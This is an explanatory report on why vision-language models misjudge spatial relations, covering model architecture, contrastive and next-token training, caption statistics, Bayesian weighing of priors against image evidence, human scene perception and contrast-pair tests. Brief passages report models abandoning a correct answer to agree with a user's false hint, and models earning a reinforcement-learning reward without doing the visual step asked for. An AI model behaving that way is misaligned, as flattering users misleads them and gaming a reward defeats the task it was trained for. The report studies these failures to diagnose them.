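# Pattern completion versus grounded checking in multimodal models: why they give confident but spatially wrong answers

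## How a vision-language model answers a question about where things are

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and operate software from screenshots. The models are very good at naming the objects in a picture but noticeably worse at saying where they are. In *Where's the Chicken?* (2026), Pyo and Chiang gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a busy picture and asked it to find the hidden object. The model correctly named a golden ring but said it was to the right of a red doghouse, when it was below the doghouse.

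A popular explanation for spatial mistakes is that training teaches a model which things go together but little about how they are laid out, so the model fills in a familiar arrangement instead of checking the picture. Whether that is right depends on how the model turns the picture into an answer and on what training rewards.

### From the picture to the next word

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen and ask, "Is the cup on or under the table?" LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient model for following how the answer is produced, because it has only three parts and much of the research on spatial errors uses it. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this open model, which was built from existing components.

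The vision encoder first takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. A cup 56 pixels wide and 56 high fills about sixteen of the 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. As it does so, it combines information from different patches, so the vector for a piece of the cup also includes some information about its surroundings.

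Next, a small two-layer network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the projector converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. These output vectors are called visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model works on, usually a word or part of a word, and each visual token represents one patch of the image.

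The language model, Vicuna, then receives the 576 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece in its vocabulary as the next one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper on the first LLaVA, write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

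Here $x_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. A one-word answer depends on how the probability of "on" compares with the probability of "under". No separate component draws a box around the cup or compares its height with the table's. Any processing like this would have to happen inside the layers of the encoder and the language model.

### Attention

Those layers (32 of them in the smaller LLaVA-1.5) move information between tokens by attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made the core of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key by taking their dot product, and the result is a score for how relevant the second token is to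 the first. The head converts the scores into weights and adds up the values in proportion. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, write the operation as

$$\text{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention weight is therefore a share: whatever one token gains, the others lose.

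The mask $M$ stops each token from drawing on later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In LLaVA the visual tokens come before the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. The language model therefore processes them in the same way whether the question is about the cup's position or its colour. Only the question and answer tokens, which come later, can pick out the patches relevant to the question.

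Attention by itself also ignores order, so a model without position information would treat an image as an unordered bag of patches, as Pyo and Chiang explain. Models therefore attach position information to each token, but LLaVA's language model numbers the tokens in a single line. A patch's right-hand neighbor comes one place later in that line, while the patch directly below comes 24 places later. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* names this flattening as one likely source of spatial errors.

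### What training rewards

LLaVA-1.5's encoder and its language model learned from different objectives before anyone joined them. The encoder comes from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports. CLIP's objective is contrastive: it rewards matching each image to its own caption among many. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The similarity $s_{ik}$ of image $i$ and caption $k$ is the dot product of their two vectors, divided by a scaling constant. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, set out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

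$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}}}$$

The first term shrinks when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second shrinks when a caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images. What the encoder has to extract from an image therefore depends on what else is in the batch. If the other captions are about dogs and beaches, recognizing a cup and a table is enough to match an image to "a cup on a table". The word "on" becomes decisive only if the batch also contains a caption like "a cup under a table".

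The language model is trained to predict the next token. Its loss is the sum of $-\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over the text, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that follow. When developers add images, they usually put the visual tokens before the text and compute the loss only on the text, so the model learns to use the image but not to predict it. LLaVA is trained this way, and *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the same rule for models that learn from images and text together from the start. Learning a picture's layout therefore lowers the loss only as far as it helps the model predict what a person or another model wrote about the picture.

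Joining the parts takes far less data. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues used 558,000 image-text pairs to align the projector with the language model, then fine-tuned on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions in the form users want, but it can also introduce odd tendencies. The first LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such questions in its training data. Text-only GPT-4 wrote that model's 158,000 fine-tuning examples, including questions about the relative positions of objects, from captions and lists of object coordinates, without receiving the images.

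Newer models usually go through reinforcement learning as well. The model generates answers to questions about images, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) discusses how the model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the visual step that the question was meant to exercise. The reward depends on the answer, so a correct guess of "on" gets the same reward as an "on" based on the image.

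### How the models of 2026 differ

Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL family keeps the three-part outline of the three-year-old LLaVA-1.5 but changes nearly everything inside it, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Images no longer have to fit one fixed size, so a larger picture yields more visual tokens. The projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The position signal has separate components for height and width, so "below" no longer means "24 places later". The language model receives features from three depths of the encoder, whereas LLaVA passes on only one set. After a short stage that trains the projector alone, Alibaba trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion tokens, including some from material on 3D spatial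 reasoning.

Other developers introduce vision at a different stage. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) contrasts late fusion, which connects a finished encoder to a finished language model, with early fusion, which trains on images and text together from the beginning. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses early fusion. According to AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, its vision encoder started from random values and learned alongside the language model by next-token prediction, so it never went through contrastive training. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes processing the image input with a single matrix multiplication, a position signal and some rescaling, after which the language model does all the visual processing. An explanation of spatial errors based only on the contrastive objective would not apply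 to either model.

Most models still use a pretrained encoder, but they may not need to. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained the competing designs from scratch on the same data with equal total computation. Models whose encoder was trained together with the language model answered questions about images as well as models with a pretrained encoder. Models without an encoder did worse, even when the language model was enlarged by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder. The gap was largest on reading text and charts.

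Much less is public about closed models. Trott therefore discusses only open models in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* and warns against assuming that findings about one group apply to the other.

### Kinds of spatial question

Someone who asks "Where is it?" may want a position in the image, such as a box around the cup, or a relation between things. The errors this report covers are mostly about relations, which differ in what a model needs to judge them correctly.

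Relative position in the picture (left, right, above, below) is the simplest case, because the patch grid contains the answer. If the cup is above the table, its patches lie in higher rows. Depth is harder because the grid has no axis for it. A model has to infer whether the cup is in front of the kettle or behind it from cues such as which object hides part of the other. Pyo and Chiang point out that even position signals with separate height and width components carry no depth. Questions about size also depend on depth, since a cup close to the camera can cover more patches than a wardrobe at the far end of the room.

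A cup is "on the table" if the table physically supports it. A lamp hanging over the table is above it in the picture but not on it. A question may also have two correct answers, depending on the viewpoint. "In front of the man" can mean nearer to the camera than he is or, as Trott notes, ahead of him in the direction he faces.

Test questions often mix these kinds. What'sUp, a 2023 benchmark that many later studies reuse, includes photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. Chen and colleagues turned these into questions with the options left, right, on and under. A model could get "on" right by comparing heights in the picture, without recognizing that the table supports the mug. The question about the cup in the kitchen has the same ambiguity.

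### The explanation as an argument

The full explanation seldom appears in one place, so the account below combines several sources. Pyo and Chiang come closest to stating all of it, Qu and Xie provide statistics on which concepts appear together in training data, and Chen and colleagues provide measurements of attention.

1. **Pretraining favours co-occurrence.** Matching captions and predicting words both reward a model for picking up which things appear together. They give it little reward for picking up how those things are arranged.
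2. **Models therefore complete patterns.** Given a question about a cup and a table, a model answers with the arrangement that usually goes with cups and tables. In Pyo and Chiang's example, the picture is upside down, with the clouds below the grass, and the model may still report clouds above grass.
3. **Models do not check the scene.** They do not test the candidate answer against the visible picture, so moving the cup under the table need not change the answer.
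4. **Attention analyses confirm it.** When LLaVA-1.5 produces its answer, only about a tenth of its attention goes to the visual tokens, although they make up about nine tenths of the input.

The conclusion is that vision-language models give confident but spatially wrong answers, and that the errors lean towards the usual arrangement.

Completing patterns doesn't imply failing to check the picture, since a model can be biased towards "on" and still answer "under" when the picture plainly shows the cup on the floor. The "therefore" in the second premise is also a separate claim, because a model could be biased towards usual arrangements for some reason other than its pretraining objective. Confidence appears only in the conclusion, so the argument also needs the premise that a familiar pattern produces a high probability whether or not it matches the picture.

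## What pattern completion and grounded checking mean

A single answer cannot show whether a model completed a familiar pattern or checked the picture. If the cup is on the table and the model answers "on", it could have done either. To tell which, someone has to move the cup under the table and ask again.

Pattern completion means answering with what usually goes with the objects and words present, so the answer doesn't change when a change in the image makes a different answer correct. Grounded checking means testing a candidate answer against the visible scene, so the answer changes when the relevant part of the scene changes. If a model changes its answer about a cup's position to "under" because the kitchen wall is a different color, it is sensitive to the image but isn't checking where the cup is.

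Both come in degrees. Moving the cup might lower the probability of "on" from 95% to 60%, which leaves the answer the same although the picture clearly had an effect. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, therefore measure grounding by probabilities. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, in which "book" had one token for the object in the scene and an unrelated token for the spoken word. Their measure is the average of

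$$\ln \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{scene with the matching object})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{scene with a different object})}$$

which is positive when the matching object makes the word easier to predict. The same comparison works for the cup: how much more probable is "under" when the picture shows the cup under the table than when it shows it on top?

### Sensitivity and second looks

In everyday use, checking means that a person doubts a first impression and looks again. Some models can do something similar. In "thinking with images", which OpenAI's o3 popularized, a model crops and enlarges parts of the picture while it reasons (*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, 2026).

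Grounded checking doesn't require a second look at the image. LLaVA-1.5 has no way to look again, but its answer "under" still counts as grounded if it would have answered "on" had the cup been on the table. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) argues that even when a model does look again, in many cases the enlarged crops have no causal effect on its answer. One way to test this is to give the model a crop of the wrong region and see whether the answer changes. It is clearer to call the act of looking again a "second look" and to use "grounded checking" only for the answer's sensitivity to what the image shows.

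### Errors that look similar

Several other failures can produce the same wrong answer. They differ in what happens when the cup moves:

| What the model does | Cup on the table | Cup under the table |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the scene | on | under |
| Completes the usual pattern | on | on |
| Guesses at random | on or under | on or under |
| Agrees with a user who suggests "under" | under | under |

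Failing to see is missing from the table because it doesn't determine an answer. If the cup is too small for the encoder to resolve, the answer has to come from somewhere else, often the prior, which is the probability the model gives an answer before it takes the particular image into account. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which the model's representation of the image carries no information about the answer, so the probability of each answer equals its prior. Poor vision can therefore cause pattern completion, but so can a failure to use what the model has seen, and the two causes can't be told apart from the model's answer alone. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, use the term "visual ignorance" for cases where a model can represent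 the decisive evidence but doesn't use it to determine the answer.

Errors from random guessing do not lean towards the usual arrangement. Random guessing can also make a model look better than it is. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes "chance success", in which a model with no strong expectation gives the correct unusual answer by luck.

Object hallucination means reporting an object that isn't in the picture. Expectations can cause this too, as when a model still reports a baseball glove after it has been edited out. But in many spatial errors, all the objects are present and the model gets their positions wrong, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the golden ring and the doghouse. POPE, a widely used hallucination benchmark, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, so a model could do well on it and still misplace objects.

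A model may also give up a correct answer for one the user seems to prefer, which is how *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) defines sycophancy. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly count three soccer players, then agree with a user's false hint that there are two. Removing the hint restores the correct answer, whereas an expectation learned in training remains whatever the user writes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) disputes that a tendency to please the user explains all of this, because language models also shift towards a claim when the prompt attributes it to someone else. On this view, the hint is evidence that a model has to weigh against its other evidence.

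### Weighing expectations against the picture

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine an expectation with evidence. The probability of an answer is proportional to its prior times how well it fits the image:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{image} \mid \text{answer})$$

The last factor is the probability of getting this particular picture if the answer were true. *Residual Decoding* (2026) expresses the prior as an average over all the images that might have come with the question. Researchers usually estimate the prior by asking the question without an image.

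Suppose the only possible answers are "on" and "under", and the prior for "on" is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The picture shows the cup under the table, but the view is poor, so such a picture is only 10 times as likely if the cup is under the table as if it is on it. Dividing 19 by 10 leaves odds of 1.9 to 1 in favour of "on", a probability of about 66%.

| How many times likelier the image is under "under" than under "on" | Odds of "on" to "under" | Probability of "on" |
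|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 19 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.19 to 1 | 16% |

The answer flips at a ratio of 19, where the evidence exactly cancels the prior.

A model that ignores the picture and a model that weighs weak evidence correctly will therefore both answer "on". If the second model's prior is accurate, the cup is on the table in about 66 of every 100 pictures with evidence like this, so "on" is the best answer to each of them. The model will still be wrong about 34 times, each time because it gives the usual arrangement when the cup is somewhere else. Such errors do not prove that a model has ignored the image.

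The defence depends on the prior being right for the pictures being tested. In a test where half the cups are under the table, the correct prior is 50%, and evidence of the same strength would make "under" about 91% probable. A model that applies its expectations about ordinary kitchens to this test will make avoidable errors, although it cannot infer the proportion of cups under the table from a single question.

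In an intermediate case, the picture is clear but the model gives it too little weight. Suppose the image is 100 times likelier if "under" is correct than if "on" is, but the model counts only half the logarithm of that ratio. Half the logarithm of 100 is the logarithm of 10, so the model treats the ratio as 10 and again gives "on" a probability of 66%.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to separate strength of evidence from weight. They gave four open models an image and a text passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a description of a gray one. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds between the two answers is

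$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior log-odds, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from text and image, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, then fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded. When both were degraded, the formula explained 80–86% of the variation in the preferences of three models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma 3. A rule that simply follows the more confident source did much worse. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave images more weight than text, yet on some questions Qwen3.5 still leaned towards the passage, because the passages stated their answers outright and supplied stronger evidence. Following the text is therefore no proof that a model undervalues the image.

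This is good support for the Bayesian form as a description of how models combine sources. Barua and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the models combine them well, and they did not vary the priors independently of the evidence. In Qwen3.5, the prior had only about 53–66% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

The method also doesn't settle the case of the cup. Barua and colleagues calculate the evidence in an image by comparing the model's answers with and without it. When the image is the only source of evidence, a clear image that the model underweights gives the same result as an unclear image that it weighs correctly. Telling them apart requires a separate measure of how clear the image is, such as how well people answer or what a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) can recover.

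### Cases that strain the definitions

If an open cupboard door hides the whole table and the floor beneath it, the picture is equally consistent with the cup being on the table or under it, and the prior is the best guide. Moving the hidden cup from the table to the floor wouldn't change the picture, so the model hasn't failed to check if its answer stays the same. The model is at fault only if it is more certain than the prior allows, or if the prior is bad.

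A model's priors may be poor. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) calculated how much of a room a robot would have to search for an object it could not yet see. Using room layouts generated by Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B as priors reduced the search compared with having no prior expectations. The reduction was less than a third of that from a prior built from real room layouts, though smoothing both priors narrowed the gap.

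In a photograph, an aeroplane that reaches only to a man's knee may be a toy beside him or an airliner far behind him. If a model answers that the aeroplane is larger than the man, it may be repeating what is usually true of aeroplanes, or it may have judged the distance correctly. Enlarging the aeroplane in the picture wouldn't distinguish the two, because the change could mean only that it is nearer. A more decisive test would be to edit the point where the wheels meet the ground so that it is level with the man's feet. The aeroplane would then appear to be beside him, and a model that judges distance should change its answer.

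Blur weakens the evidence, so a model that weighs evidence properly will shift towards the usual answer as a photograph gets blurrier. This shift is a form of sensitivity to the image. An answer that stays the same under blur is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can be justified if enough evidence survives, and a cup's position may remain visible long after its handle has disappeared.

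A model can also answer correctly without using the image, since "on" is correct for most photographs of cups and tables. Zhou and colleagues found that some answers scored as correct did not change when the images were blurred enough to erase the outlines of objects. Testing with unusual pictures only partly solves this problem, because expectations vary between models. Ma and colleagues describe test items where a model gives the supposedly surprising answer even without an image, so it is credited with overcoming an expectation it didn't have.

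### What people do

People rely on expectations too. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed five relations that distinguish a scene from a collection of unrelated objects, and illustrated each with a fire hydrant that violates it:

- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
- Interposition, meaning that solid objects hide what is behind them: a building shows through the hydrant.
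- Probability: the hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: the hydrant is larger than a building.

Ninety-six students read the name of an object and then saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second point. A dot then marked one location, and the students said whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9% of objects in normal arrangements and 45.0% of objects that violated one or more relations. Only interposition violations did not impair performance. Students had as much trouble with a hydrant on a mailbox as with a hydrant in a kitchen, so their expectations covered where things belong as well as which things go together.

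Some of this may have been guessing. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* recounts Hollingworth and Henderson's objection that reading the name first could make people more inclined to say "yes" whenever the object suited the scene. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, add that later researchers had difficulty replicating early effects of this kind. However, Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognize objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects are in their proper spatial relations. The objection matters less for a comparison with models, because a person who guesses "yes" because hydrants belong in streets is also relying on an expectation.

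Later research calls such expectations a "scene grammar". According to *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects*, its semantic rules cover what belongs where (a pot goes in a kitchen), while its syntactic rules cover arrangement (a pot needs a surface to rest on, typically a stove). Knowing only that pots and stoves occur together would not tell you which one is on top. *Processing of Scene-Grammar Inconsistencies in Children with Developmental Language Disorder* explains that large fixed objects act as anchors that predict the location of smaller ones.

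People also represent a relation separately from the objects in it. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, Hafri, Bonner and colleagues asked people to spot a target photograph, such as a phone in a basket, in a rapid stream of others. They mistakenly picked a knife in a cup more often than a marker on a garbage can, although the instructions never mentioned "in" or "on". Someone who knew only which objects go together would have no reason to make that mistake.

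People and models also differ in how they can respond to a surprise. In the eye-tracking study *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, people first looked at an out-of-place object after about 5.0 fixations on average, compared with 6.0 for an object that fitted the scene. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people look at out-of-place objects sooner. If they do, a violated expectation can make people look again, which a model that answers in a single pass cannot do.

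Models, like people, depend on context. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that all the models tested referred to an object differently depending on how well it fit its scene. Models are much worse than people at noticing spatial inconsistencies. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people picked out the inconsistent object 79–87% of the time, depending on how many objects they had to choose from, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, did so 24–38% of the time.

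### Tests that separate the two

Contrast pairs apply the definitions directly. Each pair has two images of the same objects in different arrangements, so the same question has a different right answer for each image. Researchers can photograph both arrangements, as in What'sUp, or edit one picture into the other. Zhou and colleagues use pairs such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns several of Biederman's violations into computer-generated scenes, showing the same mug in a normal place, floating, among objects it rarely appears with, or far too large.

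Scoring works best when it gives credit only if both answers in a pair are right, because a model that always answers "on" gets half the individual pictures right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs. However, unusual arrangements are often harder to see, because the space under a table is dark and partly hidden. Pairs with no usual arrangement, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate, help test for this, since failure on them suggests weak perception.

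Testing a model with blank and swapped images shows how much its answers depend on the picture. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares the real image with a uniform gray one, no image, a similar image with a different right answer, a corrupted image, and a version with its 32-by-32-pixel patches shuffled. Shuffling the patches is especially informative for spatial questions because it keeps local textures but destroys the layout. An answer of "on" without an image shows that the question can be answered from expectation, but the model may still use the image when it has one. With few options, it may also give the same answer twice by chance. Zhou and colleagues reduce that risk by requiring the answer to stay the same through seven increasing levels of blur. A model guessing between two options would do that only once in 128 attempts.

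Edits to the image region that determines the answer are more precise. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) black out only the object's pixels, then the whole box around it, and then replace it with something unrelated. Blacking out the exact pixels leaves a silhouette that can reveal the object. They also record the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shrink while the answer stays the same.

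After a picture is edited, the question about it must still have a correct answer that the model can give. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), one edit removes a stroller from a picture with the question "What is the woman pushing?", so a control version adds "none" to the options. The edit must also remove all evidence for the old answer. The scoring instructions in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) allow an unchanged answer when other valid evidence remains in the picture.

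Another test for pattern completion is whether a model's errors match the answer it gives without the image. Ma and colleagues first ask each model the question without the image to find this default answer. They then take the questions on which the default is wrong and measure how often the model still gives it after seeing the image, which they call the prior adherence rate. The questions need more than two options. If the only options were "on" and "under", every error on these questions would automatically match the default. With four options, random errors would match it only a third of the time.

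Since even a sensible reasoner's errors lean towards the usual, Ma and colleagues also measure how far the image moves the model. Their visual information gain is

$$\text{VIG} = \ln \frac{p_V}{1-p_V} - \ln \frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

where $p_V$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the correct answer with the image and without it (a small constant in the original prevents division by zero). In the worked example, the weak picture raises the probability of "under" from 5% to 34%. The gain is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, although the model still answers "on". A model that ignored the picture would give the same answer with a gain of zero. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, so Ma and colleagues could calculate it only for open models.

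## Whether pretraining rewards co-occurrence more than geometry

The first premise of the popular explanation, that pretraining favors co-occurrence, combines two claims. The first is that the text paired with images seldom describes how objects are arranged. The second concerns the training objectives, and holds that even when the text does describe arrangements, a model can match captions to images, or predict a caption's words, without learning much about them.

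### How often captions describe an arrangement

In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) counted spatial expressions in the English captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Only 0.64% of the captions contained any of twelve common expressions, and many of those uses were not spatial.

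| Expression | Share of captions | Share after removing non-spatial uses |
|---|---|---|
| in front of | 0.108% | 0.086% |
| behind | 0.098% | 0.049% |
| above | 0.090% | 0.042% |
| under | 0.270% | 0.010% |
| to the left of | 0.0009% | 0.0005% |
| to the right of | 0.0011% | 0.0005% |
| all twelve | 0.64% | 0.22% |

"Under" shrinks the most because about 96% of its uses were in phrases like "under $25". The remaining 0.22% of captions is still roughly four million, but only about 10,000 of them contain "to the left of".

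Many of these captions would teach a model little about spatial relations. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture, and web captions follow no single convention. One caption contains "right behind you" because the words are printed on the image, which does not show that relation. Other prepositions are easy to guess without the image, such as "above" in "a house above water".

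A small experiment suggests that frequency matters. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions, about four times as often as the twelve expressions combined. Kamath and colleagues gave OpenCLIP models photographs of one object behind another and had them choose between two captions. The models were right 52% of the time when the captions used "behind", barely better than chance, and 67% of the time when they used "in the background". The models had therefore learned something about depth, but connected it mainly to the more common word. This evidence comes from only one word, and Kamath and colleagues found no other like it.

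### Why people leave arrangements out

People tend not to say what is obvious or unimportant. This creates a gap between texts and the world, which linguists call reporting bias. For example, "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe".

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, apply this idea to captions. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who photographs two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog". Writing "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the positions matter, and would leave it unclear whose left is meant. When people mention a position, they usually locate the smaller, more movable thing relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

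To test whether the habit depends on the instructions, they had people caption the same 100 photographs under different sets of instructions. With those for COCO, an older dataset that didn't ask for positions, 8% of captions used one of the spatial expressions in a spatial sense. Instructions that asked for object positions raised this to 17% or 21%, depending on the wording. People can evidently describe arrangements but usually don't unless asked.

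In a smaller test with the COCO instructions, raising the minimum length from 8 words to 50 also produced spatial expressions, in 10 of 50 captions. That is about as many as the explicit requests produced, although the samples are too small for a close comparison.

Reporting bias also complicates the explanation of spatial errors. If people mention a cup's position mainly when it is surprising, captions will overrepresent cups under tables. Color shows a similar pattern, with "green banana" a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Captions with prepositions could therefore lead a model to expect unusual arrangements more often than they occur. However, Kamath and colleagues (2023) give "dog under table" as a much more common combination than "dog on table", which matches where dogs usually are. Overall preposition counts cannot establish which tendency is stronger for a given pair of objects,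 since that requires counting how often each preposition appears with the pair.

The counts also leave out "on", the most important word in the example of the cup in the kitchen. Kamath and colleagues (2026) excluded it because in web captions it appears overwhelmingly in phrases like "on sale", and a small sample contained almost no spatial uses.

### Whether scale cures the problem

A collection with ten times as many captions contains ten times as many spatial ones. Kamath and colleagues tested whether the extra examples are enough, using 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion captioned images. With more computation, errors on ordinary object recognition fell steeply, but errors on spatial relations did not. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that captions in those languages also tend to omit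 positions.

This is good evidence that more of the same web data does not teach CLIP-style models spatial relations, but it does not rule out that scale can help. In the same study, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 24 points higher on the spatial test than the 7-billion-parameter version trained on the same data. The larger language model apparently made better use of the same kind of visual input.

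The evidence linking scarce spatial captions to poor spatial performance is also mostly correlational. Kamath and colleagues' one training experiment was on counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. A similar effect for spatial relations is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

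### What contrastive training rewards

Large batches force CLIP to make fine distinctions during contrastive training. A batch of 32,000 captions may include several breeds of dog, so the model has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like. But Kamath and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that two captions in the batch are unlikely to differ only in a preposition.

A calculation shows how little even one such pair would matter. Suppose a batch contains "a cup on a table" and "a cup under a table", and a model matches everything perfectly except that it cannot tell these two apart. It gives each of the two images a 50% chance of belonging to its own caption, which costs $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Matching the two captions to their images costs the same again. By the formula for CLIP's loss, the total is

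$$\frac{4 \times 0.69}{32{,}000} \approx 0.00009 \text{ nats}$$

Learning the difference between "on" and "under" can therefore lower the loss on this batch by less than a ten-thousandth of a nat.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a model can perform without using arrangement. A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" are the same bag. The researchers gave CLIP images from COCO and measured how often it ranked a correct caption first among thousands.

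| What CLIP received | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| Original images and captions | 50.3% |
| Captions with all their words shuffled | 34.1% |
| Images cut into nine pieces and shuffled | 28.4% |

CLIP lost about a third of its correct matches when the words in captions were shuffled, which is more than the "marginal" loss Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe. Some of that loss may have occurred because scrambled text is unusual. Still, CLIP found the right caption surprisingly often when the word order no longer showed what was "on" or "under" what. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that ignoring word order is a good shortcut in contrastive training, because the data contain few captions with the same words in a different order.

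If the shortcut is the problem, training on captions with swapped words or phrases should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with such captions, along with images similar to the originals. When the model had to choose between a COCO caption and reordered versions of it, its accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The results were more mixed on a test of spatial relations, where the model chose between a true caption, such as "the cup is on the table", and the same caption with the objects exchanged.

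| Relation | CLIP | CLIP after training with swapped captions |
|---|---|---|
| on | 52% | 86% |
| above | 48% | 60% |
| below | 56% | 46% |
| behind | 56% | 29% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% |

One likely reason for the difference is that "the table is on the cup" can be rejected from the text alone. "The cup is to the left of the plate" and "the plate is to the left of the cup" are equally plausible, so a model needs the image to choose between them. Performance on left and right stayed at chance. The training may have taught CLIP more about which captions make sense than about how to compare them with the image.

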